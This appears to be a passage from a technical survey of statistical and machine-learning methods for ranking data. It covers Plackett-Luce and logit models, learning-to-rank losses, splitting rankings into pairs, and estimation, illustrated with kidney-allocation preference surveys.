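In one of their examples, A, B and C have scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise is normal, with the same variance as the logit assumes. Each simulated respondent's full ranking comes from a single draw of the noise, so fatigue can't affect it. A comes first 68.6% of the time, B 24.7% and C 6.7%. Under Luce's rule, those first choices imply that B beats C 79% of the time. But only 70% of the respondents who put A first put B second. The second choices therefore look more random than the logit predicts, and a researcher who trusted the logit would wrongly attribute the extra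 randomness to the respondents.

With Gumbel noise, unlike normal noise, the two percentages would agree, because knowing that A came first would not change the probability that B ranks above C.

Yan and Yoo repeated the exercise with five shapes of noise and 10,000 simulated surveys for each. They also ran the usual statistical test for inconsistent ranking, which should raise a false alarm in 5% of surveys. With 300 respondents per survey they found:

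| Noise | Average scale factor for the second choice | Surveys that failed the consistency test |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.02 | 5% |
| Uniform | 0.66 | 55% |
| Normal | 0.67 | 54% |
| Logistic | 0.67 | 55% |
| Mixture of two normals | 0.46 | 98% |

With five alternatives and normal noise, the scale factors fell steadily (0.82, 0.72 and 0.64), as they would if people grew less certain with each rank. One of the three-patient examples, with uniform noise and B as the baseline, reproduces the untidy pattern: when the second rank is added, A's coefficient grows slightly and C's shrinks by almost a third.

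Assuming the wrong noise distribution also distorts predictions. In the example with normal noise, a logit fitted to full rankings gives C a 9.3% chance of being the first choice, but the true chance is 6.7%. The extra ranks make the estimates more precise but less accurate. A logit fitted only to first choices gets all three chances right, as long as each alternative has its own score.

Nair, Astroza and colleagues (2017), in *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach*, describe the argument differently, saying that the alternatives left at the lower ranks are closer together, which pushes the coefficients towards zero. That can't be the reason, because the remaining alternatives are just as close together in the simulations with Gumbel noise, where the coefficients don't shrink.

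Real respondents may still be careless, but falling coefficients can't show that they are. The groups of poor rankers in a model like that of Fok and colleagues could presumably come from the same mistake. Some evidence of unreliable answers depends less on the shape of the noise. In 2002, Foster and Mourato found that nearly half of their respondents sometimes answered incoherently from one stage of the ranking to the next.

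One way to separate the explanations is to change the noise in the model. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, compared the logit with a rank-ordered probit, which has normal noise, on simulated data and two real surveys. They gave both models scale factors, and concluded that rankings may seem unreliable because of the logit rather than the effort of ranking. But normal noise could be wrong too. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, developed an estimator that doesn't assume a particular shape for the noise. The error of its basic version falls with the cube root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes eight times as many people, compared with four times for the usual methods.

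An experiment could test the respondents more directly by asking one random group to rank A, B and C, and another only whether they prefer B or C. If careful people rank by their noisy scores, the share who put B above C should be the same in both groups, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example with normal noise, that share is 73%. If everyone who put A first then ordered B and C by coin toss, the share in the ranking group would drop to 59%, and about 180 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting milder carelessness would require a larger sample. The test assumes that the presence of A doesn't change how people see B and C, which is not always true.

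### Picking the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling avoids the middle of the list. Adam Finn and Jordan Louviere introduced it in 1992, and Marley and Louviere worked out probability models for it in 2005. Suppose a respondent sees four patients, A, B, C and D, and picks A as the best candidate for the kidney and D as the worst. There are six pairs:

| Pair | What the two picks settle |
|---|---|
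| A and B | A over B |
| A and C | A over C |
| A and D | A over D |
| B and D | B over D |
| C and D | C over D |
| B and C | Nothing |

Picking the best and worst of four options gives the order of five of the six pairs. A full ranking would add only the order of the middle two, which people may be least sure about.

In one of the models, the respondent considers every combination of a best and a worst patient and picks the pair with the widest gap. The probability of choosing a pair is proportional to the weight of the best patient divided by the weight of the worst. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for patients A to D, the twelve ratios add up to 24.125, so the probability of choosing A as best and D as worst is 8/24.125, or 0.33. If the respondent instead picks the best by Luce's rule and then the worst of the other three in proportion to the inverse weights, the probability is 8/15 × 4/7,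 or 0.30. The difference is small enough that it would be hard to tell from a small survey which way people choose.

*Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst* (2017) gives the main argument for best-worst questions: people are thought to find the best and the worst more easily than the second or third best. Testing this requires an experiment that gives different respondents different formats. Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, compared pairs, best-worst questions and full rankings of five products, but it inferred the answers to the first two from people's full rankings. The comparison shows how much information each format keeps, but not which is easier or more reliable, because all the answers came from the same ranking task.

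### Choices that shape the data

Longer lists give more information per person, but that information is harder to interpret. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) uses a well-known dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They gave 4,926 different orders, compared with about 4,997 expected if everyone had ranked at random. The answers are therefore not pure noise, but nearly everyone's ranking is unique. Some of this variation comes from taste and some from carelessness in the middle places, and one ranking per person isn't enough to separate the two.

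People may favour the alternatives they see first, so surveys usually shuffle the list for each respondent. The life-support questionnaire listed the treatments alphabetically. If every physician got the same list, any effect of a treatment's position can't be separated from the physicians' preference for that treatment. Some software can estimate the effect of position, but only if the positions vary. Shuffling the questions also helps in a long survey because it spreads tired respondents' careless answers over all the questions, though it doesn't make those answers more careful.

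The physicians could give several treatments the same rank, and about half of those in the analysis did (203 of 413). Allison and Christakis assume that someone who ties B and C prefers one of them but hasn't said which, so they add the probabilities of the two possible orders. If A comes first and B and C tie, the sum is the probability that A comes first, and the tie carries no information about B and C. Turner and colleagues treat a tie as an outcome in its own right, like a draw in football, so it counts as evidence that B and C are close. The difference matters a lot in a kidney survey, where respondents might tie two patients because they are unsure or because they believe both deserve an equal chance.

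Approximating the calculation can add error to the results. With ties, the exact calculation took 60 seconds on a 1990s mainframe and the common approximation took five. But the approximation reduced the standard deviation of the eight scores from 0.76 to 0.60 and swapped the order of two pairs of neighbouring treatments.

An answer that ties all the alternatives can't affect the scores. The questionnaire had boxes for physicians who would not withdraw any of the treatments and for those who found them all equally easy or difficult to withdraw. Allison and Christakis excluded 53 physicians who had ticked a box or given every treatment the same rank. The exclusion is statistically correct, but refusing to withdraw any life support is a moral position that the results can't reflect.

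Partial rankings come in two forms. A respondent may see four patients and name the top two in order, A then B, or may see only A and B and rank those. If the four patients have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first answer has a probability of 8/15 × 4/7 = 0.30 and the second 8/12 = 0.67. Turner and colleagues found that most of the programs they reviewed handle only one of the two forms. A researcher who uses the wrong form may count patients the respondent never saw as rejected. An alternative that always wins would have an infinite best-fitting weight, so their own program adds a few made-up comparisons with an imaginary item, which keeps every weight finite and pulls them all slightly together.

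Hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do, is especially hard to measure for rankings because real decisions usually reveal only a first choice. Buying a car, for example, doesn't show how the buyer would rank the others. Yan and Yoo mention surveys that ask buyers to name another product they seriously considered, which gives a second choice but relies on memory. Punj and Staelin (1978) came closer to real decisions by asking students to rank colleges that had already accepted them, but a kidney survey can't be checked against respondents' real decisions in these ways.

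### Combining comparisons with ratings

A ranking can't show whether a person likes all the options or none of them. Nair, Astroza and colleagues used a survey of interest in self-driving cars, which asked people near Seattle to rate four ways of using one on a five-point scale. To fit their ranking model, they turned the ratings into rankings and dropped everyone who had rated all four the same, including both people who liked every option and people who liked none. Together with other exclusions, such as missing data, this cut the sample from 4,786 adults to 1,365.

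Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) use both comparisons and ratings in *The Benefits of Diversity*. In their model, SCoRa, a comparison depends on the difference between two items' scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A rating depends on the difference between one item's score and a threshold, so rating a patient works like comparing that patient with an imaginary one of middling merit. The model estimates both the threshold and the scores from the data. They prove that raising a rating can never lower that item's score relative to the threshold, and that when ratings and comparisons have an upper limit, so does the effect of any one answer on the scores.

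Their main finding is that, for a fixed budget, a mixture of ratings and comparisons can beat either alone when the order at the top matters most and the researcher directs the comparisons towards the leading items. Ratings quickly separate the good items from the bad, but many of the best items get full marks, and comparisons can then rank them. The top of the ranking is also what matters when choosing who receives a single kidney.

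The argument assumes that ratings take less time and effort to collect than comparisons. Fageot and colleagues say that comparing two items takes more effort than rating them, especially with long texts or videos, but Shah and colleagues found that people finished comparison tasks faster. Most of the studies that Fageot and colleagues cite found comparisons more accurate, and the only exception they know of is Wang and Shah (2019).

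They tested how well SCoRa recovers scores using simulated ratings and comparisons generated from the same known scores. Shah and colleagues suspect that real people don't compare two patients by first scoring each. If so, ratings and comparisons measure somewhat different things, and pooling them would give a precise estimate of neither. A survey could test this by fitting the two kinds of answer separately and checking whether the weights for age, dependants and years waiting agree.

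## 2000 to 2010: ranking algorithms built for search engines

Ranking web pages for a search engine resembles ranking patients in a kidney survey. When someone types a query, a simple program fetches up to a thousand pages that might suit it, and a scoring function sorts them from best to worst. The function scores each page using features such as how often the query's words appear in its title. To train it, engineers have people grade some of the pages for each query, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (excellent). Computer scientists call the task of training such a function "learning to rank".

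The training data are therefore ratings, which most of the methods convert into comparisons. Shah and colleagues found that comparisons derived from ratings can be less accurate than direct ones. But a thousand pages form about half a million pairs, so grading each page once requires far fewer judgments than comparing every pair.

*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) sorts the methods into three families. Pointwise methods predict each page's grade separately, pairwise methods predict which of two pages should rank higher, and listwise methods assess the whole list together. The families differ in their loss, a number that measures how badly the current scores fit the graded examples. Training adjusts the scoring function in small steps to reduce the loss.

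Suppose pages A, B and C have grades of 2, 1 and 0. A pointwise method might use squared error as its loss. Predicted grades of 4, 3 and 2 put the pages in the right order, but their squared errors add up to 12. The squared errors for predictions of 0.9, 1 and 0 total only 1.21, although these predictions put B above A. Minimizing this loss would favor the second set of predictions.

### RankNet

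Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced a pairwise method called RankNet. It takes two pages with different grades, calculates a score s for each from its features, and turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If A has the higher grade,

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

loss = −ln P(A above B)

The loss is close to zero if A is far ahead, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and roughly as large as the gap if B is far ahead. The computer uses gradient descent, which means it works out which small change in the scoring function would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats with other pairs.

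If w = e^s, the probability becomes w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. RankNet gets its scores from a neural network with 569 features instead of fitting a separate weight for each player or treatment. Burges and colleagues thought the Bradley-Terry model too restrictive because it can't represent a ranking in which every comparison is certain, but RankNet can't do so with finite scores either.

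RankNet was trained on about 3.5 million pairs and tested on 2,834 new queries. It scored 0.488 on a quality measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.460 for RankProp, which learns from single pages. Replacing RankNet's neural network with a weighted sum, the form that most preference surveys use, lowered its score only to 0.477, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Some pairwise methods, such as RankSVM, have no probability model. According to the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, RankSVM's loss is 1 minus the difference between the better page's score and the other's, and is zero once that difference reaches 1. The scores sort the pages but don't predict how often people would disagree about them.

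### ListNet and ListMLE

Pairwise methods ignore the fact that the goal is to order a list, as Cao, Qin and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank*, objected in 2007. Their method, ListNet, calculates one set of probabilities from the grades and another from the model's scores, and makes the second match the first. It could do this for every possible order, but there are too many orders for a long list. The usual version considers only which page comes first:

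P(A first) = exp(s(A)) / (the sum of exp(s) for every page in the list)

loss = −(the sum over pages of P*(page first) × ln P(page first))

P* is the probability calculated from the grades. Putting grades of 2, 1 and 0 into the same formula gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After a first round of pointwise training, *MagicSelector* (2026) uses a loss of this form to choose software tools for an AI agent.

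The formula for P is Luce's rule. If P* is instead the share of respondents who picked each patient as best, the loss is the one McFadden's conditional logit minimises.

ListMLE came a year later, from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. It treats the correct order as a series of choices:

loss = −ln [ w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Plackett-Luce probability of the order A, B, C. Because Xia and colleagues used a weighted sum of features as the score, their model has the same formula as the rank-ordered logit that economists had used since 1981.

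To compare the losses, suppose the model gives A, B and C scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which correspond to weights of 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities of A over B, A over C and B over C are then 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, so the RankNet loss is 0.41 + 0.22 + 0.41 = 1.03. The whole order A, B, C has a probability of 8/21, so the ListMLE loss is 0.97. In the other rows of the table, the same three scores are assigned to the pages in a different order.

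| Order of the pages by score | RankNet | ListNet | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| B, A, C (top two swapped) | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.48 |
| A, C, B (bottom two swapped) | 1.73 | 0.96 | 1.66 |

RankNet's loss is the same for the mistake at the top of the list and the mistake at the bottom. ListNet's is larger for the one at the top, and ListMLE's is larger for the one at the bottom. A listwise loss therefore doesn't always penalize mistakes more at the top, where people look first.

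ListNet can also give a correct order a larger loss than a wrong one. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 put the pages in the right order, but their loss is 2.13, more than for either mistake in the table, because the gaps between the scores are much wider than the gaps between the grades. Xia and colleagues count this as a defect, and for a search engine it probably is, since only the order matters. In a survey it could be an advantage. If 67% of respondents pick patient A, a model that predicts 99% should get a larger loss than one that predicts 67%.

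In the researchers' tests on a public benchmark, ListMLE did better than ListNet. The benchmark had 106 queries with about 150 graded documents each, but only three grades, so many documents tied. ListMLE needs a complete order, so the researchers drew one at random from those that agreed with the grades, which made most of the order in each training list arbitrary. Allison and Christakis handled ties in their physicians' rankings better, by adding up the probabilities of all the orders that fit.

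### Making mistakes at the top cost more

Search engineers often judge a list by its normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, defines it in two steps. Each page contributes a gain of 2^grade − 1, divided by a discount that grows with its position:

DCG = the sum over pages of (2^grade − 1) / log2(1 + position)

NDCG = DCG / (the highest DCG that any order of the pages could have)

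Grades of 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 3, 1 and 0. The discounts for the first three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2.

| Order | DCG | NDCG | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/1 + 1/1.58 + 0/2 = 3.63 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1/1 + 3/1.58 + 0/2 = 2.89 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 3.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Gradient descent can't use NDCG directly. A small change in a page's score usually leaves the order of the pages, and so the NDCG, unchanged. When two pages do change places, the NDCG jumps. The gradient is therefore either zero or undefined, and doesn't show how to change the scores to improve the ranking.

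Minimising the number of misordered pairs can make the top of a ranking worse. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) describes a query with only two relevant pages out of 100. If they are ranked first and last, 98 pairs are in the wrong order. Moving them to second and third place leaves only two such pairs, but the top result is now irrelevant.

LambdaRank solves this by setting the gradients directly instead of deriving them from a loss. In RankNet, each pair pushes the better page up and the worse one down. The size of the push is the probability the model gives the wrong order, which is 2/3 for the swapped pairs in the example. LambdaRank multiplies this by how much NDCG would change if the two pages traded places. The push becomes 0.67 × 0.20 = 0.14 for the top pair but only 0.67 × 0.04 = 0.02 for the bottom pair, so training concentrates on the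 mistakes that people would notice.

It is not obvious why LambdaRank should maximise NDCG. Burges suggests changing a trained model slightly in many random directions and checking whether NDCG ever rises. If it falls in all of 459 directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. He reports that LambdaRank passes tests of this kind.

LambdaMART uses the same pushes to train decision trees. A tree splits the pages into groups with yes-or-no questions about their features and gives each group a number. The computer fits one tree to the current pushes, adds a fraction of each group's number to its pages' scores, sorts the pages again, and fits the next tree to the new pushes. A combination of LambdaMART models won one track of Yahoo's ranking competition in 2010.

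### Which family leads now

LambdaMART remains a standard choice for tabular data. *EvoRank* (2026) notes that XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs for fitting boosted trees, include it. *DenoiseRank* (2026) describes one version as among the best tree-based methods.

The German retailer OTTO found that a neural network can outperform LambdaMART. In *Industry Insights from Comparing Deep Learning and GBDT Models for E-Commerce Learning-to-Rank*, Lutz, Wilm and Duwe (2025) trained three kinds of network on 43 million records of customers' searches, each once with RankNet's loss and once with a listwise loss like ListNet's. They compared each network's NDCG with that of OTTO's existing LambdaMART model, first counting the products customers clicked on as relevant, and then those they ordered.

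| Network | Clicks: listwise | Clicks: RankNet | Orders: listwise | Orders: RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Tower (the simplest) | +4.32% | +3.70% | 0.00% | −1.48% |
| Cross-Encoder | +4.32% | +4.63% | −0.30% | −0.59% |
| Transformer | +2.16% | +3.09% | −1.48% | −1.78% |

For orders, the listwise loss did better with all three networks, but for clicks the better loss depended on the network. Lutz and colleagues conclude more generally that the better loss depends on the network. In an eight-week trial on OTTO's website, the simplest network with the listwise loss raised clicks by 1.86% and revenue by 0.56%, while the number of products sold stayed about the same.

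Pointwise methods do best when the grade itself matters. *Beyond Surrogates* (2026) trained models with all three kinds of loss on simulated data and measured how far each fell short of the best possible result. The pointwise loss fell short by 0.23 on labelling items correctly, compared with 0.33 for the pairwise loss and 0.34 for the listwise loss. The order was reversed on NDCG, where the pointwise loss fell short by 0.067, the pairwise by 0.036 and the listwise by 0.028.

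For language models that sort search results, "pointwise", "pairwise" and "listwise" refer to how many documents the model processes at a time. A model that processes one at a time is pointwise even if its developers trained it with a listwise loss. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, explain the trade-offs. Sorting 100 documents takes 100 pointwise evaluations or up to 4,950 pairwise comparisons, although sorting algorithms need fewer comparisons. Listwise methods process several documents together and tend to be the most accurate, but their results depend most on the order of the documents in the input.

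The gap between pointwise and listwise methods may be closing. *RankSteer* (2026) corrected the scores of a pointwise method and found that it then performed only marginally worse than listwise ones. Evidence is also mixed for training reward functions, which score an AI system's actions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites gains from pairwise losses in mathematical reasoning and in judging speech quality, but no consistent gain in Atari games.

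### What a preference survey can borrow

The losses are the easiest part to apply to surveys because they are already models of choice. RankNet doesn't need grades. Burges points out that it can learn from any set of pairwise preferences, including those of a confused judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Like the Bradley-Terry model, though, RankNet gives each alternative a single score, so it can only average these answers and can't reproduce the cycle.

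Scoring by features also carries over to moral choices. RankNet can rank pages that were not in its training data, just as a kidney model can rank new patients. A neural network or a set of trees can also find combinations of features that a researcher would otherwise have to specify. A tree could capture, for example, a tendency among older respondents to give less weight to a patient's age.

But all these methods usually score one item at a time. *Learning to Comparison-Shop* (2025) points out that even with a listwise loss, an item's score doesn't depend on the other items on offer when the model ranks new items. OTTO's Transformer did take the other products into account, but it was the worst of the three networks on orders. Shoppers' choices may still depend on what else they see, even though modelling that dependence didn't help here.

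Search engines also have far more data than studies of moral choices. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) uses a public dataset with 30,000 queries, about 125 pages for each and 136 features. Its 3.75 million grades are enough to train a network with about 800,000 adjustable weights. The most dedicated participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study answered 600 questions each. A network with 800,000 weights could fit one person's answers perfectly, including the careless ones, and still predict new answers badly.

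A deeper difference is how they treat disagreement. Burges assumes that the correct order is "deterministically known", so if A has a higher grade than B, the target probability is 1. If two thirds of people prefer patient A to patient B, a target of 1 keeps pushing the scores apart, while a target of 2/3 stops once A's score is 0.69 higher. RankNet can use either target, and Burges and colleagues suggested in 2005 that researchers could measure such shares by asking several people, since preferences are more subjective than categories. The engineers chose the target of 1, and a survey researcher can replace it with the measured share.

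The theory behind ListMLE rests on a similar assumption. Xia and colleagues prove that with unlimited data ListMLE finds the most common order if the rankings meet a condition. For each pair of neighbours in that order, any list with the pair the right way round must be more common than the same list with the two swapped. This holds when people differ by accident around one order. The five respondents who split over patients A, B and C actually disagree, and their rankings don't meet the condition. The order A, B, C is twice as common as B, A, C, but two people rank the patients C, B, A and nobody ranks them C, A, B.

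### If the items were patients

The discount in NDCG reflects how people read search results. They start at the top and soon stop, so a mistake in tenth place hardly matters. Now suppose NDCG is used to score a ranking of ten patients who need a kidney. If the difference in gain is the same within each pair, swapping the first and second patients lowers NDCG 31 times as much as swapping the ninth and tenth.

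NDCG gives the most weight to mistakes at the top of a ranking, which is backwards if nine kidneys are available for ten patients. Swapping the first two patients changes nothing, because both receive a kidney, but swapping the last two changes who goes without. With only one kidney, the swap at the top matters, but NDCG would still count mistakes between second and third place, which affect nobody.

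The gains are another problem. Grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have gains of 1, 3, 7 and 15, so one page with the top grade counts as much as fifteen with the lowest. This convention is convenient for ranking web pages, but using it to rank patients would mean making a strong moral claim that no respondent had made.

Burges reports that LambdaRank also works with measures other than NDCG, and that only the multiplier has to change. With nine kidneys, the measure could be the number that go to the right patients. A swap would then change the measure only if it moved a patient into or out of the top nine.

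A researcher studying how people weigh age against waiting time has no reason to discount the lower ranks just because they are low, because the choice between the last two patients can reveal as much about those weights as the choice between the first two. The lower ranks should count for less if respondents answer less carefully further down the list, but a survey has to measure whether they do.

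## From 2012: splitting rankings into pairs, and how much information is lost

Researchers can fit a model to whole rankings, as in the exploded logit and ListMLE, or first split the rankings into pairs, which computer scientists call "rank breaking". The ranking A, B, C becomes three answers (A over B, A over C and B over C), which ordinary Bradley-Terry software can treat as answers to three separate questions. OpenAI split rankings this way when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

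### Which pairs to keep

Suppose 105 people rank patients A, B and C exactly as the Plackett-Luce model predicts for weights of 4, 2 and 1, so that 40 give the order ABC, 24 give BAC, and so on. The correct odds are two to one for A over B, four to one for A over C and two to one for B over C. Splitting the rankings into pairs reproduces these odds only if the researcher keeps the right pairs.

| Comparisons kept from each ranking | A over B | A over C | B over C |
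|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 70 to 35 | 84 to 21 | 70 to 35 |
| First place against both others | 60 to 30 | 60 to 15 | 30 to 15 |
| Second place against third | 10 to 5 | 24 to 6 | 40 to 20 |
| Adjacent places only (first against second, second against third) | 50 to 29 | 44 to 16 | 46 to 25 |
| Both others against last place | 30 to 11 | 64 to 11 | 64 to 30 |

Only the top three rows give the right odds. Keeping only adjacent places drops the comparison between A and C whenever B is between them, as in the orders A, B, C (40 people) and C, B, A (5 people). This throws away 40 of A's wins over C but only 5 of C's wins over A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining pairs gives weights of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1. Asking more people would only make the researcher more certain of these wrong weights.

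An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. In 2013, Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which ways of splitting rankings into pairs give consistent estimates under the Plackett-Luce model. Comparing the alternative in a given place with everything below it does, because each place is a new choice by Luce's rule from the alternatives that are left. Combining the comparisons from several places is also consistent, and so is keeping all the pairs, since that uses every place.

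In 2014 they extended the analysis to other random utility models. With normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, keeping all the pairs is the only consistent choice. Keeping them all works because the share of people who put A above B is the same in a ranking as in a pair question. The researcher must still fit Thurstone's formula to those shares, not the Bradley-Terry formula.

The case in the bottom row of the table could easily come up in practice. If a survey asks people to name two patients for two kidneys, in no order, we learn only which patient each person ranked last. Splitting those answers into pairs makes A appear to beat C by almost six to one.

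In 2016, Khetan and Oh split partial rankings into pairs by taking only the alternatives whose exact place is known and comparing each with those below it. They weight each comparison by one over the number of alternatives below the higher-ranked one. If someone picks a favourite out of ten patients, the nine comparisons get a weight of 1/9 each, since they all come from one decision. In the order A, B, C, the two comparisons with A get a weight of 1/2 each and B over C gets a weight of 1. The method estimates the odds correctly with or without these weights, but more precisely with them.

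### Two ways to fit the weights

The standard way to fit whole rankings is the MM algorithm (for "minorization-maximization"), which David Hunter applied to the Plackett-Luce model in 2004. It starts with any positive weights and updates each one as follows:

new w(A) = (number of times A was chosen) / (the sum of 1/(total current weight of the options) over every choice that included A)

Each ranking of three patients counts as two choices, the first among all three and the second between the remaining two. If all the weights start at 1, A's new weight is the number of times A was chosen divided by a sum over the choices in which A was an option. Of the 105 people, 94 ranked A first or second. A was an option in all 105 first choices, which add 1/3 each to the sum, and in the 45 second choices that followed a first choice of B or C, which add 1/2 each. A's new weight is therefore 94/57.5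 = 1.63. The same calculation gives 1.03 for B and 0.51 for C, a ratio of 3.2 to 2.0 to 1. After a second step the ratio is 3.7 to 2.0 to 1, and with further steps it converges to 4 to 2 to 1.

The likelihood is hard to maximise because it contains the logarithm of the total weight of the options in each choice, so the best value of each weight depends on the others. MM replaces that logarithm with a straight line that touches it at the current weights, which lets each weight be solved for separately with a simple equation. The simplified likelihood is never higher than the real one and equals it at the current weights, so raising it can't lower the real likelihood.

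The algorithm's speed depends greatly on its implementation. Turner and colleagues timed three programs that use MM on the 5,000 sushi rankings, and the programs took between 0.1 and 23 seconds.

Maystre and Grossglauser proposed a faster method in 2015. In it, a counter moves at random between the three patients. Each choice in the data raises the rate of moves from each rejected patient to the chosen one by 1 divided by the number of options. In the example, 60 people chose A from all three patients and 10 chose A over B for second place, so the rate from B to A is 60/3 + 10/2 = 25. The rate from A to B is 30/3 + 5/2 = 12.5. Moves in the two directions balance if the counter spends twice as much time on A as on B. The shares of time on the three patients are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are the correct weights divided by their total.

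One round gives the exact answer here because the data are idealised, but with real data it gives a close approximation. Repeating it with the total current weight in place of the number of options leads to the maximum likelihood estimate. The method is called spectral because the shares of time form an eigenvector of a matrix built from the rates. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method for pairs and compares it to PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages.

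### Who has beaten whom

Neither method can give sensible weights if one patient always wins. A finite estimate exists only if, however we divide the alternatives into two groups, each group has a member that someone ranked above a member of the other. A single ranking never meets this condition, because nothing ranks above its top alternative. Two opposite rankings meet it, and so do three pair answers that form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the estimate can exist because a respondent was inconsistent.

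Longer rankings make the condition easier to meet. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) reports simulations in which estimates based only on first choices failed to exist in 3 of 300 datasets, while estimates based on more of each ranking always existed. For real horse races, Han and Xu removed horses that had won or lost every race and horses that had run fewer than ten times.

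More data of the same kind will usually supply a missing win, but not a missing comparison. If a survey compares young patients only with each other and old patients only with each other, no number of answers can put the two groups on one scale unless the model links them through shared features. Software may hide this problem. For example, Turner and colleagues' program would still report how young patients compare with old ones, but only the made-up comparisons it adds would link the two groups.

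### What splitting costs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the full-ranking and all-pairs estimators for scores that are weighted sums of features. They proved that both converge to the right weights if the Plackett-Luce model is true. With enough data, the full-ranking estimator has the lower variance because it is the maximum likelihood estimator, which no well-behaved estimator can improve on when the model is correct. Their guarantee for smaller samples is weaker for full rankings, which they attribute to a loose proof.

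They also ran a simulation with three randomly generated features, sets of four or nine alternatives, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators became more accurate with more rankings. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine alternatives than with four.

Han and Xu measured the difference by simulating about 5,800 rankings of three to six alternatives each, drawn from a pool of 200, and estimating the standard deviation of the fitted scores. The last column of the table follows from their estimates, because halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data.

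| Part of each ranking used | Standard deviation of a score | Rankings needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.124 | 1 |
| All pairs | 0.131 | 1.12 |
| First two places | 0.159 | 1.64 |
| First place only | 0.220 | 3.15 |

Splitting rankings into pairs wastes about a tenth of the data here, while ignoring everything after first place wastes about two thirds. We can calculate the loss from splitting exactly when all the alternatives are equally good. In that case, the all-pairs estimator needs 4% more rankings for sets of three, 15% more for sets of ten, and never more than a third more.

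Han and Xu's algebra also shows that the all-pairs estimator uses only each alternative's average rank, choosing weights that make the average the model predicts match the observed one. With three patients, it therefore can't distinguish one who always comes second from one who comes first half the time and last half the time. If everyone ranks the same set, the estimator puts the alternatives in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

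These comparisons all assume that the Plackett-Luce model is true. The five respondents who split over the kidney don't fit it. For them, fitting the full rankings gives B 1.5 times the weight of A, while fitting all the pairs gives B 1.3 times. More data would not close that gap, so it makes little sense to ask which method is more efficient.

### Why the error bars come out too narrow

Pairs from one ranking aren't independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so the third pair adds nothing once we know the other two. A is also more likely to beat C in rankings where it beats B. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A beats both B and C in 57% of rankings, compared with 53% if the two results were independent.

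Treating pairs from the same ranking as independent doesn't bias the all-pairs estimator, because average ranks don't depend on whether the pairs are independent. But it makes the usual error bars too narrow, since the software counts a ranking of three alternatives as three answers when the respondent made only two choices. If k alternatives are equally good, the true variance is (k + 1)/3 times what the software reports. The error bars should therefore be 15% wider for sets of three and almost twice as wide for sets of ten.

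Han and Xu give a formula that allows for the dependence. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. A simpler remedy is to resample whole respondents with replacement, refit the model each time and see how much the weights vary. Resampling individual pairs would again treat them as independent.

They recommend the all-pairs estimator partly because its error bars are faster to compute. Computing error bars took them about one second for all pairs and 48 seconds for full rankings. The formula for full rankings averages over every possible order, and a race with 14 horses has 87 billion of them. But researchers can instead base error bars on the choices people actually faced, as Turner and colleagues' program does, so speed isn't a strong reason to split rankings.

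### Which patients to show together

Suppose a researcher can ask 900 pair questions about ten patients of about equal merit. If each patient is compared only with the next one on a list, there are nine pairs with 100 answers each. To compare the first patient with the tenth, the researcher has to add up nine estimated gaps, and the result has a standard error of 0.6. If the questions are spread evenly over all 45 pairs, with 20 answers each, the standard error for the same comparison is 0.2. The first design would need nine times as many answers to be as precise.

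Hajek, Oh and Xu proved a general version of this in 2014. The error depends on how well the sets link the alternatives. The spectral gap measures this, and it is small when only a few comparisons connect one part of the pool to the rest. They also showed that random sets, which usually link the pool well, are close to the best possible design, whether the researcher fits the full rankings or all the pairs. Shah and others found that the design matters in a similar way for comparing pairs and for picking the best of a set.

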